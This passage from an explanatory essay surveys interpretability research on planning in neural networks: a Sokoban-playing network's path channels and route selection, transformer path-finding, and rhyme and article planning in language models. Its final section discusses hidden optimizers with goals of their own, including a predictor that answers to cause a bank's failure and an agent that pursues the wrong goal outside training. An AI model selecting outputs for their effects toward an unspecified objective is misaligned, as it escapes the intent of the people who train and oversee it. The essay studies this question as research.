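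In many channels, a high activation on a square means that the player will push a box from that square in a particular direction. Other channels represent the player's steps in the same way or combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. Some are hard to recognize because they use negative values or are shifted, so that a push from one square appears on the square above it.

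| Group | Channels | What the activation on a square represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Player movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave the square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several of these directions together |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Next move | 8 | The move the player is about to make |
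| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other 37 are non-path channels.

A single map of arrows can store only one direction per square, but two boxes may pass through the same square at different times. The network handles this with separate channels for near and distant moves. Short-term channels predict box moves well for about the next 10 steps, and long-term channels for about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

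Suppose one box will cross a square to the right, and another will later move down from the same square. The long-term "down" channel is active at that square well in advance, but the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive. Once the player has pushed the first box through, this inhibition stops and the stored "down" passes into the short-term channel. The network therefore stores some information about the order of moves, which wasn't visible in the drawings of decoded plans.

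### Building a route from both ends

The network builds routes with kernels, which are small blocks of weights. A 3-by-3 kernel determines how much a square and its eight neighbours in one channel add to that same square in another channel. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board, so each kernel works like a local rule.

The network starts its routes in the part that reads the image of the board. This part contains only linear steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights together into a single 9-by-9 kernel for each channel. In the "right" channels, these kernels activate squares to the right of a box, where the box could go next, and squares to the left of a target, from which a box could arrive.

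Other kernels then extend these fragments. If a square is active in a "right" channel, one kernel activates the next square to the right and another activates the one to the left. The network can therefore continue a route forward from a box and backward from a target. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

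Signals from the board image and the object channels keep the plan from extending past the target or into a wall. They add negative values at those squares, which cancel the extension.

If we leave out the details of the network's memory and pretend that there is just one channel per direction, the rule looks roughly like this:

a_d(x) ← f( b_d(x) + α·a_d(x − d) + β·a_d(x + d) + t_d(x) − γ·Σ a_e(x) )

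Here a_d(x) is the activation for direction d at square x. The term b_d(x) comes from the board and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. The next two terms extend a route forward from the square before x and backward from the square after it. The term t_d(x) is the contribution from turns. The sum covers the other directions e, which suppress d on the same square. The function f keeps the result between −1 and 1.

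A kernel of this size moves information only one square at a time, but every layer has its own path channels, so a route can grow by several squares before each move. On a 20-by-20 board, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

Bush and colleagues had suspected from their drawings of decoded plans that the network searches forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel. The kernels confirm this and show how it happens.

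The network also updates its plan when the player moves. The new image of the board adds a negative value where the last step was, which removes that step from the plan. The next-move channels then pick out the direction stored at the player's position, spread it over the whole board, and pass it to the part of the network that chooses the move.

### Erasing a dead end

The kernels that extend a route can also erase it, because they carry negative values along it just as they carry positive ones. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20-by-20 level where the obvious route fails.

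The network extends a route backward from the target until it reaches a junction. The route could turn there, but the kernels for going straight are stronger, so the straight direction suppresses the turn. The route then runs into a wall, bends, and hits a second wall. The network then puts a strongly negative value on the square of the second wall. The extension kernels carry this value back along the route, which weakens the activation for going straight at the junction and lets the turn become active. The network extends a new route from the junction, and it meets the route coming from the box.

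To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network then kept the bad route and tried to connect the two ends straight through the wall.

They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which the activation of a planned step had fallen by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels, so the mechanism explains most of these drops in distant plans but only about half of those in near ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that many of the others come from competition between directions or from rules that prevent boxes from getting stuck.

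A simpler network uses a similar method to solve mazes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes this early experiment at FAR AI, the research organization behind the Sokoban work. The network learned to predict the correct path from solved mazes, without rewards. Its output at each step suggests that it marks dead ends as negative and both ends of the path as positive, then spreads these values through the corridors. At a junction, the spreading pauses until only one corridor remains undecided.

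These mazes have only one path between any two points, so the network never has to choose between two working routes. The evidence is also weaker, because it comes from watching the output change rather than examining the weights. Still, it suggests that a network can learn this kind of pruning without reinforcement learning.

### Choosing between two equally good routes

In Sokoban, a box often has several ways to reach a target. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally good. They followed the activations tick by tick, numbering both the steps and the three ticks in each step from 0:

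1. At step 0, tick 1, the beginnings of both routes are already visible. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" have similar activations.
2. Over the next ticks, the straight kernels extend both routes and the turn kernels bend them towards each other. Stop signals keep them from running past the target.
3. By step 1, tick 2, "down" has won on the box's square and "right" has faded.
4. The remaining extension ends at about step 2, tick 1.

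The network makes the choice in the third step through a winner-takes-all mechanism. In the short-term channels, each direction adds to its own activation and subtracts from the activations of the other directions on the same square, so even a small lead grows.

In an invented example, "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and at each tick a direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half the other direction's old value. After one tick the values are 0.53 and 0.49, and after five they are 0.83 and 0.19. In the real network, "down" wins because its self-reinforcing weights happen to be slightly larger than those for "right".

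When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, neither direction could suppress the other, and both routes stayed active. Competition through these weights therefore determines which route the network chooses. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so the network can store a later move while it selects an earlier one.

In their probe study, the researchers had found no sign that the network held several plans at once or had any mechanism for choosing between them. But its weights show that it holds two candidate routes at once, compares the strength of their activations, and keeps one. This is search by the definition used here, at least among routes for a single box.

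But the comparison doesn't directly measure which route is better. In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

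The network thus favours whichever route connects first or most strongly. This is usually a short route, because short routes take fewer ticks to build. A conventional search program would instead calculate the length of each route and pick the shortest.

### Testing the account

If the path channels store the plan, the network should play much worse without the information accumulated in them. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the channels' stored values with those the network produces when it is given only the previous board and starts with an empty memory. This keeps whatever the network can compute in one step but removes everything from earlier steps. They didn't set the channels to zero because that would also remove what the network computes from the current board.

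Removing stored information from the 59 path channels reduced the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since removing stored information from a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels directly on 10,000 moves to try to make the player do something other than what the network had chosen. They counted a change as successful if any of the alternative directions worked. The success rate was 86.3% for box movement, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes, and 53.2% for player movement, compared with 20.7%.

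The advantage for boxes is small, and the two margins of error overlap. The advantage for the player is much larger, but part of it may come from a difference in levels, because the researchers had tested the probes on the hardest set. They say that the player's score is still low because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included other moves. Changes to the next-move channels succeeded about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because these channels come just before the output.

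A channel labelled by hand works better than a trained probe, possibly because the earlier probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They could do this because they read 192 stored numbers per square and were trained only to predict the player's or the box's future direction.

A probe can predict a plan accurately and still be an imprecise tool for changing it. Suppose an object channel tends to be active near the end of a box's route. A probe can use this channel to predict the route better, even if the channel doesn't determine where the box goes. Steering the network along the probe's direction then changes this channel as well, and may disturb something unrelated.

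The account also helped the researchers repair a failure on larger boards. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the walls around the edge. Its last part, which chooses the move, accepts only that size, so they replaced it with a probe of 135 weights to let the rest of the network run on larger boards. The modified network solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but no larger ones. It solved the 20-by-20 level with the dead end but failed on versions 30 or 40 squares wide.

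This happened because activation in the path channels weakens as a route gets longer, and the network had never needed routes this long in training. If each square passed on 90% of the activation, for example, only about 4% would be left after 30 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2. The network then solved the 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level and zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop that the network couldn't erase, and the activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The successful repair is good evidence for the account, because the account led to a specific change that worked on boards far outside the training data. But the change affected many kernels at once, so its success doesn't confirm every detail.

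Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only one trained network. Other teams have independently trained networks with the same architecture that play about as well and also benefit from extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues are therefore fairly confident that these networks learn the same algorithm, but they can't prove it. A network with a different architecture, or one trained on another game, might learn a quite different algorithm.

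### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the player's moves only through the short-term path channels, which predict the next move almost perfectly. But they report that some unlabelled channels matter and seem to be used on harder levels. The 10.5% drop when the non-path channels lose their stored information shows that the path channels don't hold everything the network remembers.

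The simplified rule also omits a lot of detail. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels that extend routes between "down" channels, many had the expected pattern but most did not. Most of their explanation also leaves out one part of the memory, although fixing that part at its average value lowers performance by 21%.

Some of the network's behavior remains puzzling. The player sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another box, and then returns to the first. This saves steps, but the account doesn't explain when the network switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

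Researchers also haven't fully explained when the network drops a plan. Negative values from walls explain how it abandons a blocked route. But the mechanism described so far handles each box separately, so it doesn't obviously explain how the network rejects the tempting push in Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, where no wall is in the way. Taufeeque and colleagues mention rules that prevent boxes from getting stuck, but haven't traced how these rules work.

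Researchers can explain from the weights how the network rejects impossible routes and chooses between possible ones, but not yet how it judges that a possible route will cause trouble later. This gap matters for deciding how much the network evaluates its plans.

### Why this network was readable

Because the network's memory is laid out like the board, researchers could display a channel as a picture and compare it with what happened next in the game. Sokoban's rules are also local, so a kernel that covers a square and its neighbours can represent a move directly.

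The network applies the same kernels to every square at every tick, so understanding one kernel can explain what happens on many squares and at many ticks. Leela's attention weights, by contrast, differ between positions.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, compares the Sokoban network's 1.28 million weights with the 124 million of GPT-2 small, an early language model. About 0.8 million of the Sokoban network's weights are in the last part, which turns the finished plan into a move, leaving about half a million for the part that builds the plan.

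It also helped that individual channels had recognizable meanings. In language models, researchers usually need an auxiliary network such as a transcoder before they can label anything. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a related tool and automated circuit-finding methods on the Sokoban network, but only inspecting the channels and kernels by hand worked well.

People would find it hard to inspect a much larger network this way, and the slides raise the possibility of using the Sokoban network as a test case for automating the work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran such a test, based on the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung gave six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents used models from spring 2026 and had no internet access.

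Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung listed. The models may have encountered the original paper in training, but other research systems using the same models recovered at most 19.2%, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The agents were best at finding what a probe could read from the network. They had more trouble using this information to change the network's behaviour, and they failed to discover that the network builds its plans from both ends.

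## Do networks trained only to predict sequences plan ahead?

The Sokoban network learned from rewards, which directly favour foresight. But a transformer trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can also learn to work out a route in advance. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through trees and identified most of the algorithm it used.

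### Finding a path through a tree

Each input describes a tree with 16 nodes, in which every node except the root has one parent and at most two children. The input lists the parent-child links in random order, then names the root and a goal at the end of one branch. The network has to continue with the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It has 6 layers and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it predicted the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

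At the root, the network often has to choose between two children, and nothing near the root shows which one leads to the goal. Working backward from the goal is easier because each node has only one parent.

Suppose root A has children B and C, C has a child D, and D has a child G, which is the goal. In the first layer, the network copies each parent's name onto the token of its child, and copies the goal onto the last token. In the second layer, the last token looks up G and finds its parent, D. In the third layer it looks up D and finds C, and in the fourth it looks up C and finds the root, A. The path from A to G goes through C, so the network outputs C.

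Probes support the first step. They could read a whole link from the child's token with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used a strict form of activation patching. If the attention head in the third layer only identifies the node two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place. When the researchers swapped outputs between such trees in every layer, the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links.

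The network looks ahead, because it computes later steps of the path and uses them to choose the next one. This doesn't amount to search, though, because only one path leads up the tree from the goal, so the network has no alternatives to compare.

### How the number of layers limits one forward pass

Each layer after the first climbs one link, so this six-layer network can climb five. For longer paths, the network also starts climbing from other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths on tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. If the last token holds a path from the goal up to some node, and a comma holds a path from that node further up, a later layer can join them. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced these stored paths with ones from other trees, the predictions didn't change for goals up to four links away, hardly changed at five, and changed a lot beyond that.

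When its layers don't allow it to look ahead far enough, the network falls back on a heuristic. In its last two layers, it raises the probability of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a dead end can't lead to a distant goal.

Joining partial paths extends a network's reach much faster than following one link at a time. If each token stores everything within k steps of its node, joining two such sets covers up to 2k steps. With six layers, doubling could reach about 2⁶ = 64 steps instead of five. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes in a graph are connected at distances of up to 3ᴸ steps, or 729 steps for six layers. According to theoretical work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not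 Others* (2025), the number of layers needed for such problems grows only logarithmically. Depth therefore limits what one forward pass can compute, but a large language model with dozens of layers could in principle follow very long chains.

Training may not find a search algorithm. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a set of one-way links between points, a start and a goal, and trained them to predict the next point on a path. Randomly generated examples rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and networks trained on them failed when they had to look further. A six-layer network was almost always right when trained instead on examples in which every lookahead distance was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help.

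The researchers traced which attention weights mattered on 2,000 inputs and found that this network joins partial paths for every point at once, much as described above. They found no such algorithm in an untrained network. This is search in the sense used here, because the network works out where several branches lead and picks one that reaches the goal. But the ability extends only slightly beyond the training distances. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

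As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger networks didn't clearly do better. Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers won't learn to search robustly through standard training, though they allow that much larger ones might behave differently. Ye and colleagues explain such failures more hopefully. In their analysis, a network learns the general algorithm from examples within its capacity, but learns a heuristic based on how many links each point has from examples that exceed it. When they removed the examples that exceeded the network's capacity, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

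A language model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps, because each new token brings another forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines whether even a one-layer transformer can solve the tree problem this way, by writing the path from goal to root and then reversing it. If a model writes down nothing useful, its number of layers limits how many computations it can carry out one after another, even if each one joins long partial paths. The computation at a later token can use results from an earlier token, but only in a higher layer, so the hidden computation never starts again from the bottom. Plans that need a longer series of computations should therefore leave some trace in the text, although people may not be able to understand it.

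### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful traces

Solving path-finding problems reliably requires look-ahead, but most ordinary text can be predicted quite well without it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a transformer's computation before an output contained about later outputs. For sequences generated from a formal grammar, this information was mainly about the next few tokens, while in path-finding it extended to much later tokens.

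*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations contain information about later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only later. In breadcrumbs, the same information that helps predict the next word also helps predict later ones. For example, a model that recognizes a recipe can use that fact to predict both the next word and the word "oven" two sentences later.

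Training can produce pre-caching because the model's computation at one token affects its errors at every later token. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as used at position i, the total gradient is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j greater than i reward the computation at position i for helping at a later position j. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models performed.

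They first built a task that a small transformer can hardly solve without pre-caching. The network reads random numbers x one at a time. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is too hard for a two-layer network, so it should compute each sine when its number arrives. With p = 0.3, the loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a network that always answers zero. Even with p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed, the ordinary network learned to compute them in advance.

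The result was very different on natural text, where a model with GPT-2's architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version given only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text, although training never rewarded it for preparing information for later tokens. In the Pythia family, the increase in loss from myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. All of these experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so they could hardly detect preparation over longer distances.

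*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Google's Gemma 2, features that looked pre-cached contributed less to predicting tokens further ahead than features that served the next token directly. But this result is an average over ordinary text, so it could easily hide planning that occurs only in special cases. For example, on ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes could predict the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better, even though it also comes about eight tokens later on average.

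Breadcrumbs and planning can also occur together. Suppose a model expects the word "accountant" and therefore writes "an". The expected noun helps it predict the article immediately, so even myopic training would reward computing the noun. Wu and colleagues asked whether models compute things they don't need yet, but to detect planning, researchers have to find out whether an expected later word changes the present one.

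### Rabbit or habit

Hanna and Ameisen call their two conditions for planning, described earlier, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, representing a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to that word.

The couplet about the rabbit comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. At the line break, the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a direction for that word.

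The change in the middle of the line is the evidence of backward planning. "Like a" suits an animal but not a habit, so the expected rhyme affected the words before it. Claude also had two candidate rhymes available and used one when researchers suppressed the other. That resembles search, but the experiment doesn't show whether Claude compared the lines each rhyme would require.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outside researchers can't examine. Later studies have therefore looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights.

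### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any text. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a later word and if subtracting it changes the next token, changes something between that token and the later word, and makes the later word disappear. They call it improvising when a feature matters only immediately before the word it promotes.

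Gemma-2-2B seems to have improvised its rhyme when it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features behind "habit" fell into two groups, one for sounds such as "et" and one for compulsion, which fits the phrase "had to grab".

They then ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that Gemma had solved. They found planning in 13, improvising in 11, and no clear answer in the other 36. In one of the planning cases, Gemma had to write a program that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from 0, so the second element is at position 1, and the program has to give that number after a comma. When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Gemma's choice of the comma seems to depend on features for the number it would write several tokens later.

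Another of their examples is less convincing. Gemma had to calculate tetrahedral numbers, whose formula contains the factor n + 2. The earliest feature that the researchers count as planning for this "2" is active on the word "find" near the start of the prompt, before Gemma has processed the words that specify what to find. That feature therefore can't encode a plan for this formula. Suppressing a feature that promotes "2" may disturb the program in some other way. The test probably counts some features as planning that aren't, so the count of 13 may be too high.

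### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in very short phrases, where the right answer is clear. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each leading to a noun such as "accountant", and tested whether Alibaba's Qwen-3 models chose the right article before the noun. The correct article was "a" for 353 descriptions and "an" for 105.

Every model was good at "a", which is also far more common in English. The difference was in how they handled "an":

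| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" when it should | Features for the expected noun in the "an" cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Some of the time, more often in the larger model | Far fewer when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Many, whether it succeeds or fails |

When given the correct article, models larger than 4B named the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones were moderately accurate. The middle-sized models could therefore produce the noun, but in most of their failures they apparently didn't activate it early or strongly enough to affect the article.

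The interventions described earlier, which removed or amplified the noun's features, support this. Amplifying them made "an" more likely even in the 4B and 8B models, so these models already have the necessary connections. Neither intervention had much effect on "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and need the expected noun only to switch to "an".

The model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit because the phrase is so common. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". A model is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a fixed phrase. Models with 8 billion weights or more always chose the right verb. Smaller ones often wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they could subtract, but the result didn't affect the verb.

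These tests provide strong evidence of planning, but only one word ahead. The behavior they show is also closer to look-ahead than to planning in the full sense used for Sokoban, because the model doesn't have to consider several sequences of words and evaluate where they lead.

### Little preparation for rhymes in Qwen

To complete a rhyming couplet, a model has to prepare for the rhyme over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and asked the Qwen models to write the second. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

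The researchers traced the model's circuits and found that the rhyme usually has little effect on how it begins the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line end become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound it has to match. When the researchers amplified these features early, the models with more than 0.6 billion weights produced the rhyme more than two words too soon.

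The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, which is moderate evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to lead up to that rhyme, the line should have made the rhyme easier to find, but it made almost no difference.

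In a minority of couplets, the 14B model seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used the features responsible to steer the model in ordinary stories, only about 10% of its outputs were coherent, contained the intended word and led up to it. They therefore conclude that planning several words ahead is rare even in this model.

### A more optimistic result in 23 models

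Maar and colleagues reach a different conclusion, describing implicit planning as a universal mechanism. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They calculated steering vectors from 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, then added one of these vectors at a single token at the end of a new first line.

In most models, steered second lines ended in the new sound about as often as unsteered ones rhymed correctly. For example, without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

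However, steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of forward planning. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing the model's activations there may only change how the model represents the word's sound. The model could then write most of the second line without preparing a rhyme and retrieve the altered sound only at the end.

Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. In every model, the original rhyme sound came back more often than chance. After steering, the new sound came back at a similar rate. The remaining words in the second line therefore made the rhyme more likely, even without a first line to rhyme with.

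This test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. They steered the model while it filled in the last word, which may have promoted the rhyme so directly that the preceding words hardly mattered. But the result of Maar and colleagues could come partly from meaning instead of sound. First lines ending in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or the sky, and a second line on the same subject makes another such word likely. Their steering vectors, averaged from such lines, may encode the subject as well as the rhyme.

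They also traced how the rhyme reaches the second line in Gemma-2-9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but contribute mainly near the second line's end. Giving only these two heads their steered outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets examined. The circuit in Qwen also retrieves the rhyme late, so the two studies may differ less on the mechanism than on how much preparation should count as planning.

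### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui compared the information that probes can read from 14 models in the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with the information those models use. They concentrated on the line break because a model that prepares a rhyme before the second line could store it there. Probes trained on 1,000 couplets could predict the coming rhyme at this point in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, the probes' accuracy advantage at the line break over the next position rose steadily with model size, from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

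They then patched activations between pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If the model uses rhyme information at the line break, a patch there should make the second line rhyme with the other word. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 63% of attempts at the best layer. In the other 13 models, patching every layer at the line break at once succeeded at most 7% of the time. Patching the last word worked in most models, including Llama-3.1 70B. These models apparently get the rhyme from that word whenever they need it, although the same information is readable at the line break.

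In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break during the forward pass. Patching the last word works in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They replaced only the last word's activations and recorded these heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting those outputs into a normal run changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, about 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

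The patching results come from only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The average is plausibly between 48% and 78%. The difference from the other models is still large, and steering with many more examples gave the same pattern.

But moving a rhyme to the line break doesn't require planning the line, since the heads may transfer only the sound to be matched and not a particular word. Ma and Rui also counted only which rhyme the model produced, not whether the words before it prepared for it. Maar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. When they steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break, the second line favoured the new rhyme about as much as when they steered at the last word.

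### Differences between models, tasks and training

Size alone can't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma-2-9B at the line break, though Ma and Rui didn't test that model. Ma and Rui found no such effect when they patched Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1 70B, which are both larger. Something in the models' architecture or training must matter, but neither group identified it.

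Planning also varies with the task within a single model. Hanna and Ameisen repeated their article test in Spanish, where the model must choose "el" or "la" to match the gender of the coming noun. Even the larger Qwen models chose "la" correctly at most 60% of the time, and changing the noun's features had little effect because few of them were active. In Chinese, which Qwen handles much better, a number needs a measure word that fits the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for the expected nouns between ten sentences, the model produced the other sentence's measure word in up to 52% of cases. They conclude that models learn planning one common task at a time. Failing to find planning in one task is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't plan in another.

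Most of these models have had further training after learning to predict text, so they aren't pure predictors. Comparisons with base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, are therefore especially useful:

- Maar and colleagues tested the base version of every model except the largest Qwen. They found signs of planning in these too, though weaker.
- The base Qwen models did slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an", but worse at choosing "is".
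- The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 programming tasks on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned.

Nainani and colleagues selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the comparison favours that model. But they also found planning features in the base model. In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features was enough to make it produce the right program. Together, these comparisons make it likely that prediction training alone can teach a language model to prepare for a word it is likely to write later, at least over short distances.

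Hanna and Ameisen suggest why prediction training might not encourage more planning. During training, the model always receives the correct text so far. If it wrongly predicts "a", training penalizes it for that one word, but the text then supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs must continue from its mistakes, so poor preparation leads to a larger penalty. Hanna and Ameisen expect this kind of training to put more pressure on models to plan.

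The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion weights. For larger systems, the evidence includes the experiment described earlier in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 away from "rabbit". That experiment shows more clearly that researchers can change the rhyme in advance than that the model writes the rest of the line to lead up to it. The plans found in language models so far concern which words to write next, and finding such a plan doesn't show whether the model chooses its words for their effects on a reader.

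## When does internal planning amount to an optimizer with a goal of its own?

A researcher who finds something like planning inside a predictor may have found any of four things:

- look-ahead, such as Leela's use of a future rook move to choose a knight sacrifice;
- a procedure that optimizes something in order to answer the question, such as finding the line that best fits some data;
- a model of someone else's planning, such as the route a chemist is likely to take to a compound;
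- a process that selects the network's own outputs for their effects.

A process is a hidden optimizer only if it selects outputs for their effects and nobody specified its objective. The predictor in the earlier bank example contains one if it answers "yes" because a "yes" would make the bank fail. A predictor may also use look-ahead, optimization and models of other people's plans just to answer accurately. But a hidden optimizer would probably use look-ahead too, so finding look-ahead doesn't rule one out.

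### Does the Sokoban network have a goal of its own?

In the 2026 conference version of their Sokoban paper, Taufeeque and colleagues make the boldest claim about a network's goals. They say their network is conclusive evidence that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that it plans internally and has a learned value function, an internal measure of how good its options are, that differs from the reward it was trained on.

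Taufeeque and colleagues propose the activation in the path channels as the value function, because the network keeps whichever of two conflicting routes has the stronger activation. They compare this activation to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation.

Training penalized this network 0.1 points per step, so a correct Q function should rate a 13-step route about 0.6 points below a 7-step route to the same target. The path channels don't include this penalty. As described earlier, the network chose the 13-step route when both routes in its memory were equally close to completion.

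Hubinger and colleagues worried about mismatches of this kind. In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training wouldn't show which. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might competently pursue the wrong goal. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the mismatch in their network as benign.

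The mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to one training run. The published paper reports similar path channels, route-extending kernels and competition between directions in four more networks, each trained separately. This is stronger evidence than the paper's first version offered, although the researchers labelled these networks' channels with a simple automatic method instead of examining each one by hand.

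A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the network has a goal of its own. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimizer needs an explicitly represented objective. In the Sokoban network, the same activations serve as both the plan and its score. A strong activation may mean that a route reaches a target, but also that the route had a head start or begins in a direction the weights favour. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and in their conference slides they describe the result as only "sort of a value function".

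The standard behind this objection may be too strict, though. Hubinger and colleagues treat people as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution, but the brain probably doesn't store an objective separately from everything else. They also say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

The network could also lack a step cost because it pursues the intended goal crudely, rather than because it has a different goal. It normally picks short routes even without a step cost, because they connect first.

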